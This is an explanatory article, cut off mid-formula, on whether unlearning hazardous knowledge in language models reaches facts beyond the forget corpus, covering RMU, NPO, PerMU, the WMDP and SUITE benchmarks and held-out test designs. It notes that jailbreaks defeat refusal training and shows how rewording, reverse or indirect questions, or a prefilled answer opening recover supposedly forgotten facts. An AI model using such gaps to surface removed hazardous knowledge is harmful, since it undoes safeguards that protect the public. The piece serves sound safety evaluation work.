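# Whether unlearning hazardous knowledge generalizes beyond the facts in the forget corpus

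## What does a forget corpus tell a model to forget?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses a chosen part of what it learned and keeps the rest. Computer scientists first developed it for privacy. European and Californian law lets people demand that a company delete their data, and a company that has already trained a model on that data needs a way to remove its influence without retraining from scratch. Unlearning has since gained a second use in large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. These models can learn things from their training text that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and developers may want to remove that knowledge before giving the public access.

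To remove hazardous knowledge, the developer trains the model a little further on two collections of text: a forget corpus, which specifies what the model should lose, and a retain set, which specifies what it should keep. How far the forgetting spreads beyond the sentences in the forget corpus depends first on what this extra training optimises.

### Why developers work from a sample

Developers usually guard against misuse by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that this is not enough, because people can use a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the refusal training. A model without the dangerous knowledge cannot reveal it even when the jailbreak works. Developers could also filter dangerous texts out of the original training data, but a user who can train the model further may put the information back. A company that serves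 its model over the internet can apply unlearning after any such training, as the last step before release.

One reason not to list every dangerous fact in a forget corpus is that the list would itself be dangerous. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard: green for general science that a model should keep, yellow for expert knowledge close to weapons work, and red for the weapons knowledge itself. Their public material contains only yellow knowledge, and they excluded anything their experts flagged as sensitive. They aim to reduce red hazards by removing yellow knowledge from the model, so they deliberately leave the most dangerous facts out of the forget corpus.

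Even in private, a developer could not write a complete list of what a model should forget. The same information may appear in many other places in the training data, which is why Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, call the forget corpus only a "partial" proxy for what people want removed. A model can also deduce information that none of its training texts states. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) calls this latent information, and a search of the training data will not find it. Developers also do not know exactly what a model has learned, so a forget corpus can include facts that the model never memorised and omit others that it did, as *Confess What You Know* (2026) describes.

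In practice the samples are small. For biology, Li and colleagues collected research papers from the PubMed database. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub, the code-sharing site, by keyword, had another language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive technical detail, and kept those that scored 9 or more. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* that the whole source contains about 25,000 articles and that the standard unlearning run uses only the first 600, or 2.4%. According to *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025), the training uses only fragments of each of those articles.

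### The general objective

Most unlearning methods fit one template, which Pal and colleagues write as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\,|\,x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y\,|\,x;\theta)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which start at their values in the original model. D_f is the forget corpus and D_r is the retain set. Each item in them has an input x and a continuation y, such as a question and its answer, or the opening of a passage and the words that follow. 𝔼 means an average over the items. The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the model gets worse, in some defined sense, on a forget item. The retain loss ℓ_r is lower when the model stays good, or stays the same, on a retain item. The positive number λ sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss.

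A fact that appears in neither collection has no term in this formula, so training does not directly push the model to forget or keep it. Training affects such a fact only through the weights it shares with facts that do appear, and the size of that effect depends on the choice of ℓ_f, the texts and how long training runs.

### Representation Misdirection for Unlearning

Li and colleagues proposed Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which corrupts a language model's activations partway through its stack of layers. Each layer turns every piece of the input text into a long list of numbers, its activations, and later layers use these numbers to produce an answer.

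The developer first keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and picks one layer. Li and colleagues chose early ones: layer 7 in Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, and layer 15 in the larger Yi-34B. Next comes a random direction u in the space of activations, drawn once before training, and a number c that sets how far to push along it (6.5 for Zephyr-7B, 300 for Yi-34B). If M_θ(x) denotes the activations of the changing model at the chosen layer, the forget loss is the squared distance between those activations and the random target:

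$$\mathcal{L}_{forget} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\,\big\|\,M_\theta(x) - c\,u\,\big\|_2^2$$

The retain loss is the squared distance between the changing model and the frozen copy on retain texts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{retain} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\,\big\|\,M_\theta(x) - M_{frozen}(x)\,\big\|_2^2$$

Training minimises the forget loss plus a multiple of the retain loss. Li and colleagues set this multiple, which corresponds to λ, at 1,200 for Zephyr-7B and 350 for Yi-34B. To save memory, they update only the chosen layer and the two below it. In Yi-34B, the activations on forget texts grew sharply after about 200 training steps, while those on harmless biology and computing texts stayed close to their original values.

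An earlier version of the method pushed activations in a meaningful direction, which Li and colleagues computed by comparing the model's response to "You are a novice at" some topic with its response to "You are an expert at" the same topic. Further tests showed that the direction hardly mattered and that the gain came from making the activations large, so they replaced it with a random one. The random direction carries no information about biology or hacking, so the method's only information about these subjects comes from the texts in the forget corpus. The formula doesn't specify which feature of a text will trigger the disruption. It could be a particular fact, a technical word, or the general look of a virology paper.

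The retain set leaves a similar gap. Li and colleagues collected general biology papers for it, but RMU worked better when the retain set was quite different from the forget corpus, so they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead. As a result, few of the training texts help distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology.

### Negative Preference Optimization

The other method that recurs in this literature acts on the model's output. Its starting point is gradient ascent, the most obvious way to unlearn: ordinary training lowers a model's prediction error on a text, so one runs the process backwards and raises it. The trouble is that the error has no upper limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent soon wrecks the whole model, which ends up producing gibberish. Their replacement, NPO, has the forget loss

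$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\,|\,x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\,|\,x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the changing model gives to continuation y after input x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. At the start the two probabilities are equal and the ratio is 1. Training makes the forget text less and less likely compared with before, and as the ratio falls the loss falls with it. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, it can never go below zero.

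The practical difference shows in how hard each text pulls on the weights. Zhang and colleagues show that NPO follows the same gradient as gradient ascent, multiplied for each text by

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{ref}^{\beta}}$$

W equals 1 at the start. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.18 when the model gives a text a tenth of its original probability, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. Texts the model has already forgotten therefore have little effect on further updates, which can help preserve the rest of the model. As β approaches zero, the method becomes gradient ascent. The name comes from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. NPO drops the better answer and treats every forget text as the worse one. Developers usually add a retain loss, commonly the ordinary prediction error on the retain set.

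NPO's loss makes a particular continuation less likely after a particular input. It does not apply directly to other sentences that could express the same fact, so any effect on them is again a side effect of shared weights.

### How researchers score the result

Li and colleagues also built the test that most work on hazardous knowledge uses, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, and the model's answer is the letter from A to D that it rates most probable. Guessing gets 25% right, so unlearning aims to lower the score to 25%. A score far below that would be a bad sign, because a model can reliably avoid the right answer only if it can tell which one it is.

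Li and colleagues keep the questions themselves out of training. This precaution is limited because the biology forget corpus includes the papers from which experts wrote the questions. A training paper can state the fact a question tests even when the question is new to the model, so a proper test of untrained facts has to distinguish between untrained questions and untrained facts.

Unlearning must also leave the model useful. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" has in a sense forgotten the hazardous material, but it has lost its other knowledge too. Researchers therefore report a second score for general ability, most often on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam over academic subjects. MMLU also has four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25% there too. Li and colleagues add MT-Bench, which grades conversation.

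### Forgetting documents and forgetting a subject

Researchers use the word unlearning for two aims that can conflict. The older aim concerns documents. Zhang and colleagues state it as making the model behave as if it had never trained on the forget items. The clear standard of success is a model trained from scratch on everything else. Retraining takes too much compute to do routinely, and *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents the two-part objective above as an approximation that needs less.

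The newer aim is to remove knowledge. Li and colleagues want "unlearning an entire distribution of hazardous knowledge given limited samples", so the documents serve only as examples of what the model should forget. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) makes the same distinction between data-level and concept-level unlearning, and informally describes concept-level unlearning as wanting the model to produce nothing related to some topic X.

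Suppose a developer retrained a model from scratch without the 600 articles. By the document standard, this would be perfect unlearning. But the training data would still include the other 24,400 articles, along with textbooks, reviews and forum posts on the same subject, so the new model would probably answer most of the hazardous questions as well as the old one did. By the knowledge standard, the unlearning would have failed. The standards also disagree if a model loses hazardous facts that it learned from texts outside the forget corpus, since that is damage by the document standard but the intended result by the knowledge standard.

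A developer who wants a model to forget a whole subject needs the forgetting to generalize, much as learning must generalize in ordinary training. The corpus is a sample of the subject, and if the model forgets only that sample, it will still know most of the subject.

Papers on unlearning share a vocabulary but differ on how far unlearning should generalize. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) defines an ideal forget set as the actual texts plus everything that carries the same information in another form. Jia and colleagues go further and include all knowledge and behaviour that a model could learn or derive from the forget corpus. Neither definition clearly covers dangerous facts that the corpus does not imply. Li and colleagues need unlearning to reach such facts if removing yellow knowledge is also to remove red knowledge.

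### Five distances from a training sentence

A harmless example helps to distinguish these. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget the timetable of an imaginary railway, the Tessel Valley line, which lists 200 trains. The forget corpus covers 20 of them and includes the sentence "The morning express leaves Arnby at 8:10 and reaches Colm at 8:52."

| Distance | A question to the model | Should the answer go? |
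|---|---|---|
| Rewording | What time does the early fast train set off from Arnby? | Yes |
| Inference | How many minutes does the morning express take to Colm? | Yes |
| Unstated fact | When does the last evening train leave Durrow, if the corpus never gives the time? | Yes |
| Procedure | How does one plan a journey with a change at Colm? | Sometimes |
| Different subject | When does the first train leave on another railway? | No |

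Under either aim, unlearning should at least hold when a question is reworded. A model that doesn't output the 8:10 departure time for one phrasing but does for another has not unlearned it.

Inference is more complicated, because the model may get the answer of 42 minutes by subtracting one time from the other, or it may have read the journey time elsewhere and stored it separately. If it relies on subtraction, losing either time blocks the answer. If it stored the journey time separately, that fact can survive unlearning, and anyone who also knows the arrival time can work out the departure time. A developer who wants to remove the departure time therefore has reason to remove the journey time too.

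No such logical link connects the 8:10 express to the last evening train from Durrow. They share only a subject, and perhaps the vocabulary and style of the documents that mention them. If a model forgot every rewording of the stated facts and every inference from them, but nothing more, up to 180 of the 200 trains would still remain in it. With hazardous knowledge, the unstated facts include the red ones that the developer deliberately left out, so the safety case for unlearning from a sample depends mostly on whether forgetting extends to facts this loosely related.

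To plan a train connection, you find when the first train arrives, allow a few minutes to change platforms, look up the next departure, and start again if the connection is too tight. This procedure contains no train times, so a model that has lost the whole timetable but kept the procedure can still help anyone who pastes in a timetable from elsewhere. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* classes skills of this kind separately, as higher-order concepts that arise from many pieces of information in combination. A developer would want to remove a laboratory procedure whose only use is harmful. But much of such a procedure consists of general skills, such as planning an experiment or finding out why one failed, and a model that lost those skills would be worse at ordinary science.

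Unlearning should preserve the introductory virology that medical students learn, which is closely related to the hazardous material and shares most of its vocabulary. RMU removed too much. In Li and colleagues' tests on Zephyr-7B, the MMLU average fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but the virology score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give, and computer security fell from 65% to 45%. An average over many subjects can hide the loss of one or two, and these two are the most likely to suffer when a developer broadens forgetting to cover facts that the corpus left out.

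## How can one test whether forgetting reaches untrained facts?

The basic test is to leave some facts about a subject out of the forget corpus and ask the model about them after unlearning. Researchers test ordinary learning in much the same way, using examples held out of training. The test is more complicated for unlearning because the model knows all the facts at the start and its score can fall for reasons other than forgetting.

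### The held-out design

For the Tessel Valley railway, an experimenter would first ask the model about all 200 trains and list the departure times it knows. She would split these times at random into two halves, the trained facts and the held-out facts. She would then write a forget corpus from the trained facts, run the unlearning, and ask the model about both halves again. Before and after the unlearning, she would also ask about something the model should keep, such as the timetable of a neighbouring railway.

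The split must not let anyone infer the held-out facts from the trained ones. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, state this condition for a related experiment. They retrain a model on some facts after unlearning to see whether others come back, and the tested facts must be ones that "cannot be guessed from the accessible facts". If Tessel Valley trains leave Arnby at ten past every hour, a random split breaks the condition, because anyone who knows three departures can infer the fourth. The experimenter would have to put the whole hourly service on the same side of the split.

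*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes several datasets designed so that the held-out facts give no clues to the facts being unlearned. One lists major events with the years they happened. Another splits MMLU by category. The dates are better for testing whether forgetting reaches untrained facts, because the held-out facts belong to the same subject as the unlearned ones. With the MMLU split, there is little reason to expect forgetting to spread, for example from chemistry to law.

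The facts the model is meant to keep should also come from the same field as the forget corpus. For a virology corpus, they would be facts from introductory virology, since damage there may not show up on a general exam.

### The generalization ratio

Suppose the model's accuracy on a set of questions is a₀ before unlearning and a₁ afterwards, and that guessing gives c, which is 0.25 with four options. The share of above-chance accuracy that it has lost is

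$$L = \frac{a_0 - a_1}{a_0 - c}$$

Dividing the share lost on held-out facts by the share lost on trained facts gives a single number for how far the forgetting spread. Call it the generalization ratio:

$$G = \frac{L_{held\text{-}out}}{L_{trained}}$$

G is 0 if the model forgets only what it was trained to forget, and 1 if it forgets the held-out facts just as thoroughly. The numbers in this example are invented:

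| Questions | Before | After | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained facts | 65% | 30% | 35/40 = 0.875 |
| Held-out facts | 65% | 50% | 15/40 = 0.375 |
| Harmless facts from the same field | 60% | 55% | 5/35 = 0.14 |

Here G is 0.375/0.875, or 0.43. But the model also lost 0.14 of its above-chance accuracy on facts it was meant to keep. If the same general damage affected the held-out facts, it would account for 0.14 of their 0.375 loss, and only about 0.23 would come from forgetting aimed at the subject.

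The ratio G means little without scores on the harmless questions, because training that wrecks a model completely brings every score down to chance and gives a G of exactly 1. It also means little when accuracy on the trained facts hardly changes. A fall from 65% to 63% on trained facts and from 65% to 62% on held-out ones gives a G of 1.5, which is almost certainly noise.

In the worked example, if the held-out score of 50% came from 100 questions, it would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Even if the other scores were exact, G could lie anywhere between 0.14 and 0.71. With 1,000 questions, the range narrows to between 0.34 and 0.52. It also helps to repeat the experiment with the two halves swapped, since one half may happen to contain easier facts.

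### An early proposal

A version of this design appeared in the comments on scasper's *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter imagined a grid of textbooks and exams, in which the model would unlearn each textbook in turn and then take every exam. Another replied that it would be simpler to use MMLU, which has 57 subjects, with one subject as the target and the rest as controls. The developer could use only MMLU's development and validation questions for unlearning, then score the model on the test questions.

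The commenter wanted this restriction because a textbook might state nearly every fact on its exam. A developer who has only the development questions must get the model to forget facts that those questions don't contain. The commenter thought this mattered for safety cases where people want to remove a whole category of knowledge, such as bioweapons, without knowing everything dangerous in it.

The proposal came with a score. If x is the accuracy on the target subject after unlearning, its measure of unlearning strength is

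$$S = \min\left(\frac{1-x}{0.75},\; \frac{x}{0.25}\right)$$

S equals 1 when the model scores at chance and falls as the score moves above or below chance, so a score well below chance also counts as a failure. The commenter then multiplied S by a measure of how well the model had retained each of the other subjects, and averaged the results.

S doesn't depend on what the model knew beforehand. The held-out facts in the table would get 0.47 before any unlearning and 0.67 after it, so a model that never knew much scores well without any unlearning. The proposal also leaves out a separate score on the development questions. Without one, a high test score could mean that the unlearning was too weak to remove even the trained facts, or that it removed only those. Anyone using the split would also have to check that no fact appears on both sides.

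### What can spoil the result

Duplicate facts are easy to miss. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, draws on an older set of questions about 200 famous people, which turned out to contain many repeated and reworded questions that had to be removed first. If 43% of the held-out facts in the invented example were copies of trained facts, and the model forgot the copies as thoroughly as the originals, G would be 0.43 even if the model forgot none of the other held-out facts.

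Questions that the model could not answer before unlearning also cause a problem, because they cannot measure forgetting. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) starts from a subset of WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, from which Deeb and Roger had removed duplicates and questions that test skills. Further filtering left 189 biology and 298 cybersecurity questions. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the experiments, did worse than random guessing on many of these. Dropping them left 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions.

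Measuring accuracy relative to chance corrects, on average, for questions the model never knew, but those questions still add noise. Keeping only the questions it answered correctly before unlearning helps, but some of those answers were lucky. If a model that scores 65% on four-option questions either knows an answer or guesses blindly, about 18% of its correct answers are guesses. Almost any change to its weights can turn those guesses into wrong answers, which looks like forgetting. It is safer to ask each question several times with the options in a different order and keep only the ones the model consistently gets right.

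Multiple-choice scores can understate or overstate forgetting. Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026) point out in *GROM* that making the words of a forbidden text less likely has little effect on WMDP scores, because the answers are letters. When they unlearn for this benchmark, they disrupt the model's internal activations instead. Training can also interfere with how a model chooses among four letters while leaving the facts in place. The experimenter should therefore include harmless questions in the same four-option format, to detect a general difficulty with letters, and ask for some of the held-out facts in open questions.

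Low accuracy after unlearning can also mean that the model has stopped working altogether. *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) reports a result for gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Accuracy fell from 73% to 27% on WMDP's biology questions and from 65% to 26% on MMLU. A model that produced only gibberish would score about the same on both, although the WMDP result by itself looks like nearly perfect unlearning. It is therefore worth reading some of the model's output as well as scoring its multiple-choice answers.

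### Counting the facts in a corpus

An experimenter who wants to split facts needs a list of them, and research papers and news articles don't come with one. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents LUCID, a program that makes such a list. It turns text into a knowledge graph, a network in which each link is one fact about two things, such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School).

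LUCID builds one graph from the forget corpus and another from the retain set, and deletes from the forget graph every fact that also appears in the retain graph. It then gives a language model each remaining fact and the passage it came from, and the model writes about four questions per fact. Each question belongs to a particular link in the graph, so one can measure how much of the corpus a test covers.

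Jiang and colleagues applied this to MUSE, a benchmark in which models must forget either a set of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. They extracted 24,763 facts from the news and 41,123 from the novels. MUSE's own questions covered 0.78% of the news facts and 7.11% of the book facts. These figures overstate coverage, because a fact counted as covered if a question mentioned the two things it links, even if the question was not about the link.

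Better coverage showed that MUSE's small set of questions had made unlearning look much more thorough than it was. On the news articles, Jiang and colleagues counted how many questions a model still answered with the right meaning. Gradient ascent with a retain loss reduced this number from 19 to 3 on MUSE's questions, a fall of 84%, but only from 23,605 to 21,650 on LUCID's, a fall of 8%. The gap was smaller under a stricter count, which required the model to reproduce the wording of the reference answer. That count fell by 45% on MUSE's questions and 21% on LUCID's.

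About a third of the facts in each forget corpus also appeared in the retain set. The retain loss trains the model to keep whatever is in that set. If the set includes held-out facts, the model will retain them for a reason unrelated to how far unlearning reaches, and G will be too low.

By itself, LUCID tests only facts stated in the forget corpus. To test held-out facts, an experimenter could run it on a larger collection of documents, unlearn on some of them, and keep the facts that appear only in the rest. LUCID's comparison of the forget and retain graphs would then find duplicates across the split, but only exact matches, so it would miss a relation worded differently or a held-out fact that follows from two trained ones. The extraction is also unreliable. When Jiang and colleagues checked samples by hand, 76% of the news facts and 61% of the book facts matched the text, so someone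 would have to check the list before relying on it.

### What published tests hold out

EvoMU automatically searches for better forget losses. A small language model proposes formulas, the program trains and scores a model with each one, and the language model then proposes variations on the best. For hazardous knowledge, Batorski and Swoboda describe the forget set as WMDP's biology questions and also report accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. They mention no held-out questions, so by their description every fact in the test was also used in training.

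The best formula lowered biology accuracy from 73% to 25%, which is chance level, while MMLU fell from 65% to 53%. The biology result shows that the training worked on the questions it used. Without a held-out score, the ratio G can't be calculated and could be either 0 or 1. The format problem is at its worst here because the model is trained and tested on the same multiple-choice questions, so it could reach 25% by unlearning which letter to pick.

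The search tries 65 formulas in each run and ranks them by their benchmark scores, so a fair test would also need questions that were not used in the ranking. The CIR experiments took this precaution by using 20% of the questions to develop the method and keeping the other 80% for the final comparison. This guards against tuning a method to its test, but it does not by itself keep the tested facts out of the forget corpus.

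GROM replaces training with a single calculated change to the weights, which takes about 12 seconds on this benchmark. Biology accuracy fell from 73% to 29% and MMLU from 65% to 55%. Batorski and colleagues also call the WMDP biology questions the forget set, but elsewhere in the same appendix they say the forget data came from the "WMDP-Bio forget corpus", which would normally mean the research papers released with the benchmark. It is unclear from the paper which they used, and they don't mention held-out questions either.

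If they used the research papers, they did the same as *TULIP* (2026), which unlearns on WMDP's released texts and uses the questions only for testing. This design is better because the model never trains on the test questions, but it still doesn't separate trained facts from held-out ones. The biology papers can state the facts that the questions test, so a low score reflects forgetting of both kinds of fact in unknown proportions.

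Other recent work holds out some data, but not facts. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) takes 25 facts about each topic, trains on direct and reversed questions about them, and tests on indirect questions about the same facts. Other tests use surrogate sentences derived from the forget corpus to measure whether forgetting spreads to connected facts. *RepSelect* (2026) splits the filtered WMDP questions in half, but only for retraining the model afterwards. The unlearning itself uses three paraphrases of every question.

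*RepSelect*'s materials would support the missing experiment if unlearning used the paraphrases of only one half. That would leave 95 held-out questions on biology and 149 on cybersecurity, enough to distinguish a ratio near 0 from one near 1, but too few to reliably distinguish 0.3 from 0.5.

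## Does a forgotten fact stay forgotten when the question is put differently?

Rewording is the shortest distance in the Tessel Valley table and the easiest to test. Testing it requires new questions about the facts the model trained on, but no held-out facts. Even so, the results vary widely with the unlearning method and the kind of rewording.

### Thirteen methods and four kinds of rewording

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, built a benchmark called UGBench to measure this. They applied 13 unlearning methods to two models, Phi-1.3B and LLaMA2-7B. Nine are versions of gradient ascent, NPO and DPO, each used without a retain loss and with each of two kinds of retain loss. DPO here trains the model to answer "I don't know" or something similar. Three others train a second model to be especially accurate on the facts to be forgotten, then subtract its influence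 from the original. The last changes no weights and instructs the model to act as if it had never heard of the subject.

Wang and colleagues started from models that had learned the test material in extra training. For comparison, they trained a reference model only on the facts that unlearning should preserve. Its score measures how much of an answer a model gets right without having seen the forget facts in the extra training.

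One part of the benchmark uses TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, and another uses questions about the Harry Potter books. Both test the model on rephrased versions of the questions used in training. A third part uses ZsRE, a set of factual questions, and changes more than the wording. If the model unlearned the answer to "Who is the son of Prince Charles?", it might be tested on the same question with the name Charles Philip Arthur George, on who Prince William's father is, or on the birthday of Prince Charles's son.

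The table gives some of the results for LLaMA2-7B. F1 measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct answer, so a lower score means more forgetting. PerMU is Wang and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Rephrased (Harry Potter) | Another name | Reversed relation | One-step inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 91 | 92 | 83 | 98 |
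| NPO | 89 | 92 | 84 | 99 |
| Instruction only | 97 | 64 | 85 | 80 |
| PerMU | 65 | 87 | 75 | 84 |
| Reference model | 36 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

Wang and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that existing methods typically erase only the exact wording of a fact. On the Harry Potter questions, gradient ascent scored 92 on the trained wording and 91 on the rephrased one, so the model had hardly forgotten the trained questions either. On the invented authors, when the forget set was 5% of the data, gradient ascent left the correct answer with an average probability of 83% on trained questions and 60% on rephrased ones, compared with 15% and 12% for the reference model. The tables omit the model before unlearning, which may well have already given the answer a lower probability under the rephrased wording, so it is hard to say how much the rewording matters. For ZsRE, the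 missing comparison is the score on the trained questions.

Individual answers are better evidence for the claim. After unlearning with one of the subtraction methods, a model gave the wrong genre when asked what genre an invented author was best known for, but the right one when asked which genre of literature people best recognised him for.

DPO with a retain loss shows another way forgetting can be shallow. After this training, the model's answers about the invented authors shared slightly fewer words with the correct ones than the reference model's did, but it still assigned the correct answer an average probability of 87% per token (a word or piece of a word). A model can refuse by changing only the first few tokens of its answer, so it may still complete the true answer if it is given the opening.

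### Two explanations and a method built on them

Wang and colleagues offer two reasons for the poor results. One is that the fact survives in the model's middle layers. They took a model unlearned with gradient ascent and measured how highly each layer ranked the first token of the correct answer. The token's rank rose sharply in the middle layers, much as if the model had looked up the fact, so unlearning had left at least part of the recall process working.

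The other reason is that training lowers the probability of one form of the answer but not of its paraphrases. Wang and colleagues found that unlearned models gave paraphrased answers an average probability of up to 17%. This is weaker evidence, because they give no figure for the original model or the reference model. With their own method, PerMU, the average was 9%, slightly below the 10% for the best earlier method.

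PerMU works on the words that name the subject of a question. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the model's output reacts to a small disturbance of each token, and found that tokens in the subject's name had roughly two to two and a half times the effect of other tokens. For a forget question x, the method adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's name, which gives a disturbed question x′. The model can no longer tell whom x′ is about, so its guesses at the next word fit the grammar rather than the fact. PerMU then computes a target

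$$p_{target}(y) = p(y\,|\,x') - C\,p(y\,|\,x)$$

and trains the model towards it on the original question. Here p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to next token y, and C, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the method pushes down the tokens that the model prefers when it recognises the subject. Those include the openings of paraphrased answers, so the method acts on more than one form of the fact.

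When the task was to forget 5% of the invented-author data, PerMU reduced the correct answer's probability on rephrased questions to 30%, compared with 53% for the best of the other 13 methods. PerMU was much less effective when the test used another name for the subject, perhaps because its noise only disturbs the name that appears in the training question. On one-step inferences, PerMU still scored 84, far above the reference model's 49.

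Raising C makes PerMU forget more. In Phi-1.3B, an increase from 0.1 to 0.3 cut the probability of the correct answer from 27% to 3% on trained questions and from 23% to 3% on rephrased ones, so the stronger unlearning carried over to new wordings. However, the model's score on facts it should have kept and on general questions fell from 50 to 40.

### A stricter test

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* presents SUITE, a benchmark from July 2026 that separates the kinds of question more carefully. Its four public topics are the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. A language model extracted 25 facts about each topic, another model checked them, and the researchers then reviewed them by hand.

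Each fact has three kinds of question. A direct question names the topic and asks for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic, such as which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. An indirect question, which appears only in the test, asks for the fact without naming the topic. It might ask how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred, so the model must first work out which disaster is meant.

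Each question has 15 variants: 10 paraphrases and 5 fill-in-the-blank sentences. One language model wrote the training variants and another wrote the test variants, so that a model could not succeed by learning one writer's style. A third model judges the answers. A fact counts as forgotten only if no variant elicits it.

This rule suits a safety test, since someone who wants an answer can keep asking. But it gives much higher numbers than an average would. If each of 15 variants had an independent 5% chance of revealing a fact, the fact would count as known 54% of the time. SUITE's percentages therefore aren't directly comparable to average accuracy on a benchmark such as WMDP.

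To see what the new questions add, the team also built a training set in an older style, which had only direct questions and drew its retain questions from other space missions. They unlearned the Challenger disaster from Llama-3.2-3B once with each set. The table shows the percentage of the 25 facts that the model still revealed, so each fact counts for 4 percentage points.

| Method | Older set: direct | Older set: direct or indirect | Older set: reverse | SUITE: direct | SUITE: direct or indirect | SUITE: reverse |
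|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 92 | 92 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 8 | 68 | 96 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After training on the older set, RMU appeared to have removed all but one of the 25 facts when tested with direct questions. Indirect questions brought the total recovered to 20, and reverse questions revealed all 25. Paraphrases of the direct questions did not reveal this at all. With NPO, reverse questions still revealed 23 facts.

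The reverse scores are hard to interpret because every reverse question about a topic has much the same answer. A model can output "Challenger" when given a description of a shuttle that broke apart, whether or not it retains the fact that this happened 73 seconds after launch. High reverse scores therefore show that the model still connects the description with the topic, but not that it retains each of the 25 facts. Similarly, a model could score zero on all 25 reverse questions by learning not to produce one word. The indirect questions are better evidence because each asks for a particular fact.

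### What RMU responded to

A single word seems to have triggered RMU's disruption in this experiment. The team asked the models trained on the older set ten harmless questions containing "Challenger", such as which British ship gave Challenger Deep its name. The RMU model produced gibberish for all ten. When the team wrote "challenger" in lowercase, the model gave plausible answers, though many were wrong.

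That would explain why the direct questions looked safe. They contain the word "Challenger", which sets off the disruption, while indirect and reverse questions avoid the word, so the model can still answer them. It does not explain the results after training on SUITE, where RMU's figure on reverse questions was still 96% even though the forget corpus includes reverse questions and the retain set includes harmless uses of "Challenger".

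Raising the learning rate, which makes each training step larger, did not fix the problem either. At the highest rate the team tried, the RMU model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 58% to 23.5%, slightly below guessing. Direct or indirect questions still recovered 48% of the facts from that model, and reverse questions recovered 76%.

RMU lowers WMDP scores across a whole subject, which seems at odds with these findings, but both results could occur if technical words trigger the disruption. Questions about many different hazardous facts share those words, so the disruption could affect facts the corpus never stated, yet miss a stated fact when a question is worded without them. Failure on reworded questions therefore doesn't imply failure on facts outside the corpus, or the reverse, so a developer has to test both.

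### More kinds of question or a different method

NPO's reverse figure fell from 92% to 0% when the team switched to SUITE's training data. The reverse questions may not explain the whole drop, because the retain set also changed and the team matched each forget question with a retain question of the same format. Without the matching, the figure on SUITE data was 12%, so the matching accounts for only a small part of the drop. NPO's average score on the retain questions fell from 51% before unlearning to about 40% with either training set.

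The choice of method made at least as much difference. JensUn and its successor JensUn++ trained on the same direct questions as NPO, yet reverse questions revealed only 12% and 4% of the facts. Both train the model towards a refusal and try to preserve its original outputs on retain questions. JensUn++ also teaches the model to refuse after it has begun to answer. Its forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\;\mathbb{E}_{i\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t w_t\;\mathrm{JS}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x,\tilde{y}_{<t}(i))\;\|\;r_t(i)\big)\right]$$

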